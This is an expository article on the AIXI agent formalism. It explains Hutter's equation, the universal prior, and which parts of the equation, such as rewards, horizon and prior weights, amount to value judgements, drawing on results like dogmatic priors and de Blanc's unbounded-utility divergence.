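# Utility functions in AIXI: how the formalism values experiences and how it can be amended

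## The AIXI equation, part by part

AIXI is a mathematical model of how an ideal agent would act in a world it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000. It combines two older theories: sequential decision theory, which covers planning when the agent knows the probabilities of outcomes, and Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff first published in 1964. Solomonoff induction considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. The "XI" in the name is the Greek letter ξ, Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs.

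A utility function defines the goal of an agent like AIXI by assigning a number to each way things might go. The agent acts to maximize the expected number. In standard AIXI, the number is a sum of rewards, which the agent receives as part of its input. Other utility functions can replace that sum, but without the original equation it is hard to see where they would go and what they would change.

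### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a real-valued reward $r_t$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors of its limbs, and its observations are camera images and microphone signals. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery charge, with reward or punishment from a teacher. Rewards may be rare. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

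The actions and percepts before cycle $t$ form the history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. The agent's "experience" means its stream of percepts and does not imply that the agent is conscious.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as Turing machines (the standard idealisation of a computer) that share two tapes, each machine writing on the tape that the other reads. The reward makes the two differ, because the agent has to treat part of its input as a score, while the environment doesn't have to treat the agent's output that way. Hutter includes this difference because people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, not the other way round.

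### Planning when the environment is known

The easiest case is an environment that is a deterministic program $q$, fully known to the agent. Given the actions $a_{1:t}$ (short for $a_1\dots a_t$), it outputs the percepts $e_{1:t}$. If the agent lives for $m$ cycles, each policy leads to exactly one history, and the best policy is the one whose rewards add up to the most:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\bigl(r_1 + \dots + r_m\bigr)$$

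The operator arg max returns the input that attains the largest value, in this case a policy, rather than the value itself. With finitely many actions and percepts, a computer can find $\pi^*$ by trying every possibility. For two actions and twenty cycles, it would compare $2^{20}$, or about a million, action sequences. Hutter considers this unremarkable because assuming a known program makes the problem trivial.

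Now put a probability distribution $\mu$ in place of the program. For every history and action, $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the probability that the next percept is $e_t$. The chance may lie in the world itself, or the world may be deterministic and the agent merely ill informed about it; the mathematics is the same. Hutter's name for the agent that maximises the expected total reward under a known $\mu$ is AIμ. Its value function $V^*_\mu$ assigns to each history the reward that the agent can still expect if it acts as well as possible from there on:

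$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\bigl[\,r_t + V^*_\mu(h_{<t}a_te_t)\,\bigr]$$

The value is zero after cycle $m$, the end of the agent's life. The bracket adds the reward from the current cycle to the value of the resulting history. The sum averages this total over every possible percept, weighted by the percept's probability, and the max picks the action with the highest average. Because the bracket contains the same function one cycle later, the calculation starts at cycle $m$ and works backwards.

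Substituting the formula into itself until it reaches cycle $m$ gives the unfolded version, which states the agent's action directly:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\mu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}a_{t:m})$$

Computer scientists call this alternation of expectations and maxima expectimax. It describes a tree that starts at the present history and has a branch for each action, then a branch for each percept that could follow, and so on down to cycle $m$. Each leaf is a complete future with a reward total and a probability, and the agent's values are calculated from the leaves back to the root by averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions. Each max stands to the right of the sums for earlier percepts, so the agent chooses a later action based on what it has seen by then. The sums for later percepts are to the right of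 that max, so the agent has to average over them. The tree grows so fast that with two actions and four possible percepts, ten cycles already give $8^{10}$ leaves, about a billion.

The bracket contains the sum of all remaining rewards, rather than just the next one, because good actions are often rewarded only later. Hutter gives the example of an environment made up of chess games, with one move per cycle and a reward only for a win. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very badly, and it would still play badly if the reward also counted the pieces on the board. These formulas leave open how far ahead the agent should look (the horizon) and whether late rewards should count as much as early ones (the discount).

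The recursive formula is related to the Bellman equations used in reinforcement learning, which are central to sequential decision theory. Those equations are usually written in terms of a state, a summary of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. A chess position is nearly a state in this sense, since it hardly matters how the pieces got there. AIXI is meant for any environment, including one where a number that appeared once, a million cycles ago, opens a door today. Any summary chosen in advance might leave out something relevant, so Hutter uses the complete history as the state. This removes the need to assume that the rules of the world stay constant over time, that the latest percept contains all the relevant information (the Markov property), or that the agent can observe everything.

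Because AIXI's state is the whole history, no state ever repeats; each history is longer than the one before it. Even single percepts will seldom repeat, since Hutter has in mind an agent with a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ (some four billion) cycles and $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept. Ordinary learning algorithms visit the same state many times and average what follows, which is impossible here. AIXI instead learns by keeping track of which explanations remain consistent with the whole history.

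### Replacing μ by ξ

An agent in an unknown world does not know $\mu$, so Hutter replaces it in the formula with $\xi$, a weighted mixture of all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight.

The measure of simplicity is program length. Let $U$ be a universal computer, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Environments are also programs, and Hutter gives a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the weight. If fair coin flips supply the input to $U$, $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the chance that they spell out $q$.

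The credence that AIXI gives to a sequence of percepts, if it takes certain actions, is the total weight of the programs that would respond to those actions with those percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

With this in the place of $\mu$, the AIμ agent becomes AIXI. Hutter writes the result in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

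Everything to the left of the last sum is the planner from the previous case. The last sum represents the agent's beliefs. For each complete history, made up of the actual past and one possible future, it adds the weights of the programs that output every percept in that history. A program that gets the past wrong therefore drops out of every term, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. Surviving programs keep their original weights. These weights do not sum to one, but dividing them by their total would not change the best action, so Hutter omits the division. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

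Later work mostly writes the same kind of belief as a mixture of probabilistic environments $\nu$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, let the class $\mathcal{M}$ contain every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The agent learns by Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$, the weight of $\nu$ is $w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})\,/\,\xi(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})$, so an environment gains weight when it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning because $\mathcal{M}$ is arguably, in some sense,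 the most general class of environments. The weights depend on the choice of $U$, and this dependence is part of the agent's beliefs.

Strictly speaking, $\xi$ is not a probability distribution. Some programs print a few percepts and then stop, or run on forever and print nothing more. Because of them, as Hutter, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, explains, the probabilities of all the continuations of a string can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. A function that allows this is a semimeasure. For an environment $\nu$ the definition requires that the empty history have a probability of at most 1 and that, for every history and next action,

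$$\nu(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

If equality holds everywhere, $\nu$ is a measure, which is an ordinary probability distribution. The recursive and unfolded formulas agree for a measure, but Leike and Hutter show that the two formulas can differ for $\xi$ because they treat the missing probability differently.

There is a good mathematical reason to use $\xi$ in place of the unknown true distribution. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the percepts, Hutter proves that the squared differences between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu$ in each cycle, summed over the agent's whole life, have an expected total of less than $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, however long that life is. Because this bound holds even over infinitely many cycles, the differences must approach zero, and the bound is lower for simpler worlds.

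The theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes, so $\xi$ can remain wrong about actions it never tries. This gap matters for an agent, though not for a forecaster. Some mistakes are also irreversible, as Hutter shows with an example of two environments and two actions. In one environment, choosing 1 in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, and choosing 0 brings no reward ever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent without further information has to choose, and either choice forfeits all $m$ rewards in one of the environments. So no agent, including AIXI, can be the best in every world. AIXI is optimal on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, states that no other agent has a higher expected reward when the expectation is taken over all computable environments,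 weighted by the universal prior.

### The assumptions, and why no computer can run AIXI

Hutter assumes that the sets of percepts and actions are finite, that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $r_{max}$, and that the lifetime $m$ is finite. Finite percepts and bounded rewards ensure that the averages exist. A finite set of actions ensures that some action attains each maximum, whereas an infinite set might offer ever better actions and no best one. The finite lifetime keeps the reward sum from growing without limit, and Hutter adopts it to avoid what he calls technical and philosophical problems. He needs rewards to be nonnegative for a time-limited version of the agent.

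Even under these assumptions nobody can build AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then another program could run that policy inside itself and act as a hostile environment, which gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. In this environment, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the value it expects from following its policy approaches zero. But the hostile environment is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$. Because it has predicted every percept correctly, its weight never falls below its positive initial value, and under that hypothesis a deviation earns the full reward from then on. Deviating therefore eventually has the higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy is optimal. Hence no program can compute the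 policy, whichever universal computer defines the weights.

How far AIXI is from being computable depends on which version of the agent one asks for. Hutter's 2012 overview calls its actions limit-computable, which means that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, without ever signalling that it has done so. Leike and Hutter found that the exact agent is not limit-computable. One obstacle is ties, because it is harder for a program to establish that two values are exactly equal than to work out which of two unequal values is larger. An infinite horizon adds another obstacle under the unfolded formula. An agent is limit-computable even with an infinite horizon if it uses the recursive formula and accepts a value within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

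Limit computability is still far from a usable algorithm. The time-limited version, AIXI*tl*, does at least as well in Hutter's sense as any agent within a given program length $l$ and time limit, but its own running time grows with $2^l$, which is a factor of about $10^{30}$ for programs of just 100 bits. Rougher approximations can run, and Hutter reports one that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. As of 2026, Genewein and colleagues call AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence and say that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not include instructions for building an engine. The lack of a practical algorithm matters less for questions about utility functions, because the equation determines what the ideal agent would prefer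 whether or not anyone can compute it.

### Two programs and two cycles

To see how the parts work together, suppose an agent has two cycles left and two possible actions, L and R. Only two programs, A and B, fit its history (the real AIXI always has infinitely many), and B is two bits longer than A. B therefore has a quarter of A's weight, and the normalized weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. In every cycle, L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0 in world A, while L gives 0 and R gives 3 in world B.

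Whatever the agent does first, the reward it gets tells it which world it is in: L brings 1 or 0, and R brings 0 or 3. It can therefore choose its last action with full knowledge, taking L in world A for a reward of 1 and R in world B for a reward of 3. Its two options come to this:

| First action | Total reward if A is true (weight 0.8) | Total reward if B is true (weight 0.2) | Expected total |
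|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| R | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 |

AIXI takes L. In the equation, the innermost sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the bracket gives the totals in the two middle columns. The later max has already picked the best last action for each total. The outer sum then averages across each row, and the arg max selects the upper row.

The position of the later max lets AIXI choose its second action after seeing the first percept, which adds 0.6 to the expected reward here. An agent that had to fix both actions beforehand could do no better than L twice, which yields 2 in world A and nothing in world B, for an expected 1.6. An agent that knew the true world before its first move would expect 2.8. AIXI's expected reward of 2.2 lies between these because AIXI can use the first percept but has to act once without it. Information raises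 the value only because a later action can use it to get more reward, since the formula has no separate reward for learning. The best first move also depends on the weights. If B were only one bit longer than A, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, and R would be better.

The table doesn't show what L and R do in either world. L could light a lamp in A and flood a cellar in B, and the calculation wouldn't change as long as the rewards stayed the same. This is also true of the full equation. Only the bracket $(r_t+\dots+r_m)$ ranks outcomes as better or worse, and its terms are numbers that arrive inside percepts. The robot's battery, for instance, counts only through the reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward sum with a general utility function of the history and allows rewards to be removed altogether, but a history still consists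 of the agent's own actions and the percepts it receives. AIXI can therefore value its surroundings only through percepts, and two environments that return the same percepts for every course of action have the same value for it, whatever else happens in them.

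## Telling value judgements from beliefs in the equation

Hutter called AIXI parameterless in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his first paper on it, and parameter-free in the 2003 article. Later in that article, though, he writes that the choice of horizon is the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. He adds that the agent's behaviour also depends, to a lesser degree, on the universal computer that defines program length and on the sets of possible percepts and actions, though he expects no bias from these sets if they are simple enough. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, more cautiously describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free".

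The claim is reasonable in the sense Hutter has in mind. He wants a model that does not depend on the true environment $\mu$, and nobody has to retune AIXI when it moves from chess to Pacman. But a reader who wants to know what AIXI values is asking which parts of the equation somebody had to choose, and whether another choice would have led to different actions.

### A test for each symbol

A symbol in the equation expresses a value judgement if changing it can change the best action and no evidence could show which setting is correct. We can test each symbol by changing it alone while keeping the history and every hypothesis's predictions fixed. If the best action never changes, the symbol is only a convention. Doubling all rewards, for example, doubles every expected total and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the best action can change but some percept could show which setting is right,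 the symbol expresses a belief. In the two-program example, it matters a great deal whether the agent lives in world A or world B, but this is a matter of belief because the next percept will show which one it lives in.

Seven parts of the equation fail:

| Part of the equation | A change that can alter the action | What percepts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $r_t$ | Score some other feature of the percept | Whether this number is worth pursuing |
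| Summation $r_t+\dots+r_m$ | Score a life by its worst cycle | Whether good cycles make up for bad ones |
| Expectation | Go by the best case (R in the example) | How much risk is acceptable |
| Horizon $m$ | Stop counting earlier | How far ahead to care |
| Prior weights $w_\nu$ | Double B's weight (R in the example) | Where the weights should start |
| Zero value after cycle $m$ | Add a bonus for the final situation | What the aftermath is worth |
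| Reward range $[0, r_{max}]$ | Shift all rewards below zero | Whether an early end is good or bad |

The horizon is in the table, as Hutter said, but it is one of seven entries. He could object that the reward is data rather than a parameter, because the environment supplies it. That is true of the number itself, but observing a reward of 1 is not evidence that a 1 is worth having.

Something can fail the test without being a moral question. The prior weights, for example, are beliefs in the ordinary sense, even though two people with the same goals and evidence can disagree about them. Calling them value judgements requires a further argument, given below. A famous theorem supports the use of expectation, but it justifies less of AIXI than one might think.

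### What justifies taking the expectation

AIXI ranks policies by the probability-weighted average of their reward totals. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the usual justification for averaging in the 1940s, when they derived it from four conditions on preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states these conditions for preferences over histories, which makes them easy to compare with AIXI.

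Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over histories. Write $X \succsim Y$ if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and $X \sim Y$ if the two are equally good. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ plays $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
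- Independence: for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $X \succsim Y$ if and only if $pX + (1-p)Z \succsim pY + (1-p)Z$.
- Continuity: if $X \succsim Y \succsim Z$, there is some probability $p$ for which $pX + (1-p)Z \sim Y$.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ on histories represents them, meaning that $X \succsim Y$ exactly when the expected value of $u$ is at least as high under $X$ as under $Y$. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

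Completeness and transitivity give a ranking. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that an AI needs at least these two, because without them its preferences don't support choosing a most preferred outcome. Transitivity is hard to dispute, but completeness is less obvious. Bowling and colleagues point to virtues such as justice and mercy, which a person may find impossible to compare rather than equally good. Independence made early readers sceptical of the whole theorem. It requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, since the chocolate outcome is the same in both. Continuity rules out priorities that no chance of gain can outweigh, such as a rule that safety always comes first and profit only breaks ties. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes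 that anyone who holds that a reward signal can express every goal has to reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

Accepting all four axioms justifies maximising the expectation of some utility function $u$, but doesn't determine which one. AIXI uses the total reward as $u$, which makes it indifferent to risk in that total. For example, suppose three histories have reward totals of 6, 2 and 0. By continuity, there is a probability $p$ of getting 6 rather than 0 at which the gamble is exactly as good as a certain 2. For AIXI, $p$ is 1/3, because $6p = 2$. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total also satisfies every axiom, but its $p$ is about 0.58.

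This difference can change what an agent does. Suppose B is only one bit longer than A in the two-program example, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. AIXI then takes R, with an expected total of 2.67 against 2.33 for L. The square-root agent takes L, with an expected utility of 1.52 against 1.48 for R. The two agents have the same beliefs and data, and both prefer more reward to less, but they differ in how much they value a large total in an unlikely world.

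Bowling and colleagues show that a designer can, in principle, always build the caution into the rewards instead. For any utility function on histories, the designer sets each cycle's reward to the amount by which that cycle raised the utility. If a cautious teacher would have awarded 4 points so far and now wants to award 5 more, the teacher gives $\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{4} = 1$ instead of 5. These rewards add up to the square root of the total points, so AIXI will behave cautiously. But the teacher has to remember the whole history to work out each reward, and the attitude to risk now lies in the teacher's choice of rewards instead of in the equation.

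If the reward may depend only on the latest cycle, the four axioms are no longer enough. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, which applies when two histories are equally likely and a single extra cycle has to come before one of them. In its undiscounted form, the axiom requires the agent not to care which history gets the extra cycle, even if it likes one history much more than the other and would have to wait for it. Together, the five axioms make utility a sum of rewards for single cycles. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that preferences without memory allow each cycle to multiply the value of everything that follows, and that the plain sum requires a stronger constraint. The summation in AIXI's bracket is therefore a commitment beyond expected utility.

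The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, and in AIXI these come from $\xi$. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which extends the theory to goals with strict priorities, credits expected utility with separating the specification of rewards from the mechanics of the environment. This lets a designer say what is good without knowing how the world works. In AIXI this separation is weaker than it looks, because the weights and the rewards enter the calculation in the same place.

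### Trading prior weight for utility

The value of a policy under the mixture is a weighted sum of its values in the individual environments:

$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,V^\pi_\nu$$

Each environment contributes the product $w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$, and multiplying either factor by two has the same effect. In the two-program example with its original weights, two ways of giving B more influence are to double its weight or to double every reward in it:

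| | Expected total of L | Expected total of R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 | L |
| B's weight doubled | 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.2 | R |
| B's rewards doubled | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2 | R |

(The weights in the middle row add up to 1.2, but normalising them would leave R ahead.) An observer who sees the agent switch from L to R can't tell whether it now thinks B is more likely or cares more about what happens in B.

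There is a limit to this exchange. The weight belongs to an environment, whereas AIXI's rewards, and any utility function that replaces them, belong to a history. In the example this makes no difference because the first percept always reveals the world, so "double the rewards in B" means the same as "double the rewards in histories that only B can produce". In noisier worlds, both environments could have produced the same history. Let $P(B\mid h)$ be the probability of B after the complete history $h$, calculated with the original weights. With these two hypotheses, doubling B's weight has the same effect on every choice as keeping the old weights and replacing $u$ by

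$$u'(h) = \bigl(1 + P(B\mid h)\bigr)\,u(h)$$

A history that only B can produce gets a factor of 2, one that only A can produce gets a factor of 1, and one that both can produce gets a factor in between. If A and B give the same percepts whatever the agent does, then $P(B\mid h)$ stays at 0.2, every history gets the same factor of 1.2, and the ranking doesn't change. Shifting prior weight between two such worlds doesn't change the ranking either. A utility function on histories can therefore replace a change of prior only to the extent that the environments differ in the percepts they give. A designer who cares which of two indistinguishable worlds is real can't express that preference through either the utility function or the prior.

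### When evidence cannot correct the prior

In pure prediction, the prior is only a starting point, and evidence soon outweighs it. Doubling B's weight changes the odds no more than a single percept that B predicted with twice the probability that A did. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable binary sequence, choosing another universal computer changes the bound on wrong predictions only by a constant. They show that no theorem of this kind can exist for AIXI, because an agent's evidence depends on what it does.

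The simplest case is the earlier pair of worlds, which Hutter calls HeavenHell, where the right first action earns 1 in every cycle and the wrong one earns nothing. If the worlds have weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and the agent has a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, AIXI expects a total reward of 510 from one action and 490 from the other. The difference of 0.02 in the prior therefore determines which action it takes, and that action fixes its reward in every cycle. The first reward reveals which world the agent is in, but no later action can change its rewards.

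Hutter doesn't think the agent should be blamed for this. It made one wrong decision because it had too little information, and he suggests counting that as one mistake rather than as $m$ lost rewards. By this standard, an agent does well if the share of its decisions that are wrong falls towards zero over time, and he claimed, without a proof, that AIXI can do this for every relevant problem. One could question counting mistakes equally, regardless of how much reward each one loses. A more direct objection to the claim is that a universal prior can keep AIXI making mistakes for its whole life.

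Leike and Hutter construct such a prior. A prior is universal if it gives every environment in the class $\mathcal{M}$ a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. This definition is permissive enough that one can shrink all the weights in any universal mixture, give the freed weight to a single chosen environment, and still have a universal mixture.

Now pick any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. The favourite environment $\nu$ gives percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

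$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1, so that a value is a weighted average of future rewards.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives each percept the same probability as $\xi$ does, so no percept shifts the agent's belief between them. The weight on $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent stays 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell.

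If the agent departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.0099.

If the agent keeps following $\pi$, its expected value is the one $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$, because $\nu$ agrees with $\xi$ in that case. So whenever this value is above 0.01, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

The agent deviates from $\pi$ only when the reward it expects from following $\pi$ is close to zero. Otherwise it never takes the action that would refute its belief. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior, which is worse than guessing at random. Its error rate never approaches zero. The dogmatic prior has this effect only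 on an agent that looks ahead. With a horizon of one cycle, AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction because it ignores punishment in later cycles.

The exchange between weight and utility applies here too. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic agent acts exactly like an agent that has the ordinary prior $\xi$ but counts all rewards after a departure from $\pi$ at 1/101 of their face value. The first agent expects hell if it departs from $\pi$, while the second places little value on the rewards it would get, and their choices can't show which is which. This is the best reason for listing the prior among the value judgements. The weights function as beliefs in the formula, but setting them can steer the agent as firmly as setting the rewards.

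Leike and Hutter go further for agents with a finite lifetime. They show that for every policy, some universal mixture makes it the only optimal one, and that an "indifference prior" makes every policy optimal. With two possible actions, this prior comes from a computer that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and swaps the agent's action in cycle $t$ if bit $t$ of the key is 1. All keys have the same weight, so every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment, and the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect what it expects. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents the time-limited agent AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

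### Is AIXI still the best agent?

These results change the meaning of the claim that no other agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments. The average weights environments by a prior, and no other agent scores higher than AIXI if that prior is AIXI's own. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed this average as a measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses different weights. Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal mixture puts its score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

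Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property defined without the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter regarded this as a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

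To prove this, suppose some rival does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach. Now consider an environment that first reproduces the percepts of $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take, and 0 for ever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments". Every policy has them, so every policy is Pareto optimal, including AIXI and a policy that always takes the same action.

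One reply is that nobody would use a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the computers behind their bad priors are unnatural, and the obvious remedy is to allow only natural ones, but "natural" is hard to define. One proposal is to choose a reference computer and allow only computers that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with short programs. This rules out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because that prior's computer needs $m$ extra bits to simulate the reference computer. The proposal is much less effective against dogmatic priors. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic computer needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the reference computer. In the other direction, the program consists mainly of a description of the policy and of the reference computer itself, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. The proposal also leaves open how to choose the reference computer.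 In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without one. He imagined universal computers simulating one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely, but found that this process has no stable long-run distribution over computers.

Hutter offered a different defence in 2003, arguing that AIXI can be regarded as optimal by construction. He compared it to the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown chances of winning. The standard Bayesian solution assumes that all chances are equally likely at first and then maximises the expected winnings. Most people call this solution optimal, even though other approaches exist and nobody has proved that the starting assumption is true. AIXI would be optimal in the same way, with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as its starting assumption. This position is consistent, and the dogmatic prior doesn't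 refute it, but the prior is still an assumption, as the test showed. Occam's razor also doesn't fully determine the prior, because a preference for short programs still requires a choice of programming language.

One can also reduce the prior's influence by making the agent explore more than AIXI would. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible value approaches zero in every environment in the class, whichever universal computer defines its beliefs. To achieve this, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of value. It can also meet the criterion by entering a trap, where the best possible value is low and therefore easy to attain. Again, no percept can settle whether that is better than trusting a prior.

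### Why the utility has to be bounded

So far the argument has assumed that the sum over environments gives a finite number. For AIXI it does, because the total reward can't exceed $m \cdot r_{max}$. But the prior covers so many environments that it also restricts which utility functions one can put in place of the reward sum. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves this under three assumptions:

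- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment.
- These probabilities don't fall too fast: there is a computable function that takes the description of an environment and returns a positive number no higher than its probability.
- The utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts, and it is computably unbounded from above. This means that for any number, however large, a program can find a finite run of percepts that guarantees a higher utility, whatever comes later.

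AIXI's weights satisfy the second assumption. No program can compute $K(\nu)$, but the length of any program for $\nu$ is an upper bound on it and so gives a lower bound on the weight. Under the three assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expectation is undefined. In either case, the agent cannot choose between policies by comparing their expected utilities.

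To see why, suppose environments 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and utilities 2, 4, 8. Each adds 1 to the expectation, so the sum grows without limit. Making an unbounded utility function grow more slowly doesn't prevent this, because short programs can output enormous numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs. Given any computable function, $B(n)$ exceeds it for infinitely many $n$. For each $n$, de Blanc constructs an environment whose percepts have a utility of at least $B(n)$. A program can derive this environment's description from that of the program that output $B(n)$. By the second assumption, the probabilities of these environments therefore shrink no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 each, so the sum cannot converge. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic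 Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), an earlier paper about a single choice, had already shown that a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc considers relaxing each assumption to avoid divergence. The agent could consider fewer environments, at the expense of some of AIXI's generality. The utility function could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a percept sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, it is unbounded but its expectation is finite. He thinks the simplest solution is to bound the utility, which guarantees convergence. But somebody then has to choose the bound, and that choice affects behaviour. An agent close to its maximum utility has almost nothing to gain and will turn down gambles that it would accept under a higher bound.

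The remaining option is to let the utility depend on something other than percepts. The theorem then no longer applies, and whether the expectation exists depends on the function. De Blanc calls the restriction to percepts perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper, and compares it to assuming that people don't care about their family and friends, only about their perceptions of them.

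## Choosing what the utility function takes as its input

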